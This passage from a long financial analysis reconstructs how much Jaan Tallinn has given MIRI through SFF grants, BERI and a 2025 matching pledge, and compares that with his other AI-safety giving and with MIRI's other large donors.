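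| 2026 | $112,000 | $239,000 | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| Total | $1,098,000 | $573,000 | $761,000 | $435,000 |

The other sources were SFF's own fund in 2019, McCaleb in 2020 and 2021, the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and Moskovitz in 2026.

MIRI shared the 2024 and 2025 grants for Eisenstat with Ashgro, a charity that takes in grants for many small AI safety projects. Ashgro received half of the 2025 grant, but SFF does not give the proportions for 2024. MIRI's part of Tallinn's money for the two projects is therefore between $1.46 million and $1.56 million, if the 2026 grants go through as recommended.

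The AI Impacts grants are poor evidence of how much Tallinn or his advisers wanted to give MIRI. AI Impacts applied separately, Recommenders judged it separately, and the grants were for its support alone. One could still argue that the money is effectively support for MIRI, since AI Impacts describes its new work as being done there.

### MIRI's own list of donors

These figures can be checked against what MIRI says it received. On 30 April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed $3,372,000 from SFF, $1,631,447 from Tallinn and $1,101,000 from BERI. The total, $6,104,447, is far more than the grants for MIRI's own work.

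Part of the reason is that MIRI seems to include money given to AI Impacts in its figures. Between November 2021 and April 2026, its figure for Tallinn rose by exactly $546,000, the amount of his 2022 grant to AI Impacts. Over the same period, its figure for the Future of Life Institute also rose, from $250,252 to $412,252. The $162,000 increase is exactly what the institute gave AI Impacts in 2023.

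The rise in MIRI's figure for Tallinn does not include the $179,000 he gave AI Impacts in the same 2023 round. The most likely explanation is that MIRI had by then begun to credit his SFF grants to SFF. In November 2021 MIRI had no entry for SFF, even though SFF's rounds had already recommended hundreds of thousands of dollars for MIRI. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists nearly $900,000 from SFF by July 2022, which is presumably the $883,000 of general support from 2020. Adding that amount to MIRI's figure for Tallinn would probably count most of it twice.

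The older part of Tallinn's figure is harder to explain. MIRI's total for him in November 2021 was $1,085,447, only $1,447 more than the $1,084,000 he gave to MIRI and AI Impacts through SFF in 2020 and 2021. MIRI may have put the SFF money under his name because it had no entry for SFF. But that would leave $1,447 for everything he had given in the previous eleven years, which is less than his first cheque. Either MIRI left his early gifts out of the total, or the total excludes some of the SFF money and the close match is a coincidence.

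The $3,372,000 listed for SFF is even harder to explain. If MIRI began crediting SFF in 2023, the entry should contain Tallinn's grants from 2023 to 2025, but these total $2,536,000 even with the whole pledge and all of Eisenstat's money included. That would leave at least $836,000 unexplained.

MIRI says its totals include "matching funds leveraged" but doesn't define the phrase. If it means outside donations prompted by the 2025 pledge, the entry for SFF would include money that neither SFF nor Tallinn gave. If it means money that a donor's gift drew from someone else's match, some of Tallinn's pledge could also appear under other donors' names.

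MIRI may also have credited some grants twice. SFF's figure matches, to the dollar, the total of all the general support that SFF lists from 2020 to 2025, whoever paid for it, plus Tallinn's grants to AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 and the 2024 grant to Eisenstat. If MIRI calculated the figure that way, $1,369,000 of Tallinn's money is in both his entry and SFF's. But the match could be chance, because the sixteen separate sums involved can be combined in more than 65,000 ways, and several of those would match almost any figure of this size.

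A second list, in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, does not help much. It names a dozen of MIRI's largest contributors, each of whom has given at least $500,000, apparently in order of amount given. It includes Tallinn and BERI but not SFF, which should be near the top. MIRI may have combined SFF's money with Tallinn's, or left SFF out, as it did the Long-Term Future Fund, which its longer list credits with $788,994. Tallinn appears between Vitalik Buterin, at $5.4 million, and the Thiel Foundation, at $1.6 million, which would fit either his own figure or his and SFF's combined.

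### Whether MIRI collected the 2025 pledge

MIRI's list of donors, updated four months after the pledge's deadline, suggests that MIRI collected at least some of the money.

If MIRI had collected nothing from Tallinn's matching pledge, the SFF grants up to 2025 that name it as a receiving charity would come to $2,953,000. That total includes every Funder's money, both projects and the half of Eisenstat's 2025 grant that went to Ashgro. It is still $419,000 less than MIRI credits to SFF alone, and much of it probably belongs under Tallinn's name or somebody else's rather than SFF's. The pledge is the obvious source of the difference. If the difference came from outside donations instead, that would also suggest Tallinn paid, because he had promised to match those donations. An early payment from the 2026 round to AI Impacts or Eisenstat could explain some of the difference, but probably not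 all of it.

The exact fit described above suggests that MIRI collected the full $1,607,000, but it may be a coincidence. MIRI's audited accounts for 2025, which it planned to publish in late 2026, would be better evidence if they list income from matching pledges separately.

### A range for Tallinn's total

If MIRI collected the whole pledge, Tallinn's identifiable funding for MIRI's own work totals $3.1 million to $3.7 million.

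| Money for SIAI's or MIRI's own work | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in 2009 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Match with Evans, 2010–11 | $0 | $125,000 |
| BERI's grants | $600,000 | $1,101,000 |
| SFF grants with Tallinn as the source | $2,484,000 | $2,484,000 |
| Grant from SFF's own fund, 2020 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $3,089,000 | $3,735,000 |

The pledge creates more uncertainty than all the other doubts combined. Both totals include the full pledge, so if MIRI collected none of it, the range would be $1.5 million to $2.1 million. The high figure is also right only if BERI's undated $301,000 was all for MIRI itself. Some of it may have been for AI Impacts, since MIRI seems to count grants to AI Impacts in its donors' totals.

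Unrecorded gifts in Tallinn's own name could push the total above $3.7 million. MIRI's 2021 figure for him, $1,085,447, is a plausible upper limit on what they could add. If all of it were direct gifts rather than SFF money, the total would be about $4.7 million. That is very unlikely, because MIRI would then have left his 2020 grants out of its list altogether. Even $4.7 million is $1.4 million less than the sum of MIRI's three entries.

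## How MIRI compares with his other AI-safety giving

Tallinn's identifiable funding for MIRI since 2009 totals $3.1 million to $3.7 million, which is small compared with the rest of his giving. He gave away $51 million in 2024 alone.

### The pledge and the annual totals

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. The minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's currency. Ether's lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so his minimum for that year was $42 million. He counts his giving in "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches its final recipients, excluding the cost of administration or of developing philanthropic software.

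The MIRI column below is his general support for MIRI in that year's SFF rounds.

| Year | Minimum under the pledge | Endpoint grants | To MIRI through SFF | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $2 million | $4.3 million | $823,000 | 19% |
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $22.9 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $43.2 million | $0 | 0% |
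| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million | $54,000 | 0.1% |
| Total | About $102 million | $143.4 million | $877,000 | 0.6% |

*Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) also give slightly higher totals for those years, $23 million and $44 million, before he subtracts his overheads.

SFF's rounds do not line up exactly with his calendar-year totals. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) counts $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on to others, but SFF's two rounds that year recommended $2.8 million of his money for two such funds alone, so some of that must belong to another year. The 19% for 2020 is more reliable because, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021), most of that year's money went through SFF. That can only be true if he counted most of the second round in that year's total.

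MIRI's share fell partly because the total grew so fast. In 2020, Tallinn was giving about $4 million a year. If he had kept giving MIRI $823,000 a year, its share would still have dropped to 1.6% by 2024.

The table's totals also include non-AI causes, such as pandemic defences, so MIRI's share of his AI-safety giving is somewhat higher than its share of those totals.

The pledge ended with 2024, and Tallinn does not appear to have published a total for 2025. In April 2025 he said he had made over $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter and had promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in that round.

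His investments in companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind, on whose board he once sat, are separate from his giving, because an investor gets shares in return and may sell them at a profit. Tallinn has defended these investments partly by saying that he spends the proceeds on AI safety, so adding them to his gifts could count the same money twice. A few entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists may not be gifts either, because companies can also apply and the fund decides case by case whether to offer them a grant or an investment.

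### What he says he wants to fund

Tallinn publishes a list of priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rounds. Its AI priorities have included certification of data centres, speed limits on development, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto and a global off-switch. He has since admitted that the list badly needed updating. The list guides the Recommenders but does not bind them, and SFF says they sometimes support things outside it.

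In a 2024 comment, Tallinn wrote more bluntly that the top priority should be to "slow down the extinction race" quickly, because success would leave time for more deliberate work. In 2026 he promised at least $5 million towards a prize for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new systems. That is more than he is known to have given MIRI in total.

MIRI's campaign for an international treaty appears to fit these priorities well. But in 2024, the year of his comment, MIRI received only $54,000 from SFF's round, so his stated priorities are a poor guide to how much a given group received.

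### From his largest recipient to one of many

In SFF's first round of 2020, MIRI's $280,000 was Tallinn's largest grant, followed by $130,000 to The Future Society. In the second round, MIRI received $543,000, second to the $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Over the whole year, MIRI received more of his money through SFF than any other grantee.

MIRI has not held that place since. The table shows the largest recipient of his SFF grants each year. It includes the initiative committee's grants and counts organisations separately wherever SFF does.

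| Year | Largest recipient | From Tallinn | MIRI's general support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MIRI | $823,000 | $823,000 |
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $2,092,000 | $0 |
| 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $2,179,000 | $0 |
| 2023 | FAR AI | $3,555,000 | $0 |
| 2024 | Mila | $4,000,000 | $54,000 |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Up to $1,607,000 |
| 2026, Main Round | Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $0 |

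FAR AI, a research group, received its 2023 total in three grants. The largest grant that year was $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR. That exceeds all of Tallinn's general support for MIRI through SFF, even counting the whole 2025 pledge. The $4 million for Mila in 2024 exceeds the top of the range for his identifiable giving to MIRI since 2009.

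The Center for AI Safety and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, together received $5.07 million from Tallinn in 2024, and would rank first that year if counted as one recipient. Tallinn was on the Center's board by December 2023, according to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. His published biographies list no such position at MIRI.

Tallinn had closer ties with the two recipients he had co-founded, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. SFF's lists begin in 2019, so they omit his early support for both. They show only $145,000 in his own name for the Centre, in 2021, and $377,000 for the Institute, in 2020. By 2023 the Institute had itself become a Funder in SFF's rounds. A small recent sum from Tallinn therefore need not mean that he has lost interest in an organisation.

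#### Third place in 2025

MIRI received the third-largest recommendation of the 2025 round, behind the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and the AI Policy Institute.

But this ranking combines conditional pledges with unconditional grants. In SFF's cumulative list, MIRI is the only recipient in that round whose entire amount depended on raising money elsewhere, so it ranks last by unconditional funding. The AI Futures Project would receive $1,535,000 regardless of other donations, and the AI Policy Institute its full $1,635,000.

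MIRI had chosen to ask for a pledge. Tallinn described the pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, since SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". He said applicants were free to ignore the option.

### The 2026 Main Round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 Main Round, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. SFF lists the contributions of the two Funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, separately, and the entries add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9.0 million in Matching Pledges, and $29.0 million from Moskovitz.

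Tallinn's contribution is almost the same as the $34.33 million of 2025. Moskovitz's money was additional, so a drop in Tallinn's funding does not explain why MIRI lost its place.

These are the seven recipients for whom the round recommended more than $1 million from Tallinn:

| Recipient | Plain grant | Matching Pledge | Total from Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $0 | $2,732,000 |
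| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | $2,201,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | $0 | $2,049,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | $0 | $1,305,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $429,000 | $650,000 | $1,079,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $769,000 | $293,000 | $1,062,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $0 | $1,017,000 |

PauseAI Global is the most telling comparison with MIRI. It campaigns for a halt to developing more powerful AI, which is close to what MIRI wants from a treaty. PauseAI Global got more than $1 million of Tallinn's money in the round, so MIRI's politics were probably not the reason it was left off the list.

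MIRI may not have applied, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has not said whether it did. A grant in 2025 did not guarantee another in 2026, since past recipients had to apply again and SFF warned them that the Recommenders change every round and may have different opinions. MIRI probably knew about the deadline, because AI Impacts and Sam Eisenstat's programme, whose funding MIRI receives, both got grants in the round.

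SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money. None is an obvious source of funding for MIRI.

### MIRI's other large donors

Tallinn's donations look larger from MIRI's side, but he is still well behind its biggest donors. The list that MIRI updated on 30 April 2026 has Open Philanthropy first with $15,925,143 and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, second with $5,411,216. Tallinn's identifiable total is about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's. MIRI's three entries for Tallinn, SFF and BERI count some money twice, and even so they add up to less than two-fifths of Open Philanthropy's total.

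Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's main funders. Open Philanthropy ended up giving MIRI several times as much as Tallinn did, even though Karnofsky, who went on to run it, had taken the sceptical side in his 2011 emails with Tallinn.

That list leaves out donors who don't want recognition. Three anonymous Ethereum investors appear only in MIRI's shorter list of its largest contributors. One, who gave in 2018 and 2021, is listed above Open Philanthropy and so presumably gave more than $15.9 million. Another, who gave in 2026, is listed between Buterin and Tallinn, which suggests a gift between $1.6 million and $5.4 million. The third, who gave in 2017, is listed below the Thiel Foundation, which gave a total of $1,627,000.

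If the shorter list is in order of size, Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the largest anonymous donor have together given MIRI more than $37 million. Tallinn's $3.1 million to $3.7 million is at most a tenth of that. His funding probably mattered more in the early years, when SIAI was small and a $125,000 match was large, but this is hard to measure because records of his first gifts are missing.

His support has lasted unusually long, though. Tallinn and Thiel were both early backers of SIAI, but MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the past five years. Tallinn was still offering seven-figure sums in 2025.

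### Did he lose interest, or leave MIRI to others?

Tallinn's interest may have moved elsewhere after 2020. MIRI went from the top of his list to receiving nothing for three years, while newer groups received millions.

Tallinn's grants in the first round of 2021 make it unlikely that he had tired of MIRI's way of thinking. The two largest were $1,207,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches methods of reasoning, and $1,055,000 to LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Another $898,000 went to the work of Critch, a former MIRI researcher, at Berkeley. Tallinn could still have lost faith in MIRI's own research, but he has not said so. The 2025 pledge is also evidence against a lasting loss of interest, though weaker than its size suggests, because three Recommenders were responsible for nearly all of it.

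The other reading is that Tallinn spread his money on purpose while others supported MIRI. He had described such a strategy in 2018, and the number of recipients later grew. SFF's first round of 2020 lists 13 grants in his name, and the 2026 Main Round lists more than 110.

Tallinn's spreading of money across organisations would better explain MIRI getting a smaller share than getting nothing. He was willing to make very large grants to single organisations in the years when MIRI got none. By his own account in 2018, he gave more to groups that grew and became productive, so MIRI's drop to nothing after years of support looks like an exception to that strategy.

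Money from other donors explains the gaps better. MIRI's largest donor gave in 2021, the year Tallinn's general support stopped. Another large anonymous gift came in 2026, when MIRI was again missing from SFF's list. In 2025, MIRI held a public fundraiser and SFF recommended $1.6 million for it. The S-process would tend to produce this pattern without any decision by Tallinn, because a further dollar does less for a charity that has just received several million. A well-funded charity also has less reason to apply.

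The timing is weak evidence at best. The 2021 gift may have arrived after that year's applications closed, and the 2026 gift may have come too late to affect the Main Round. In 2024 MIRI received only $54,000, even though its list of largest contributors shows no big anonymous gift for that year. Tallinn has never publicly said that he limited his giving to MIRI because others were funding it.
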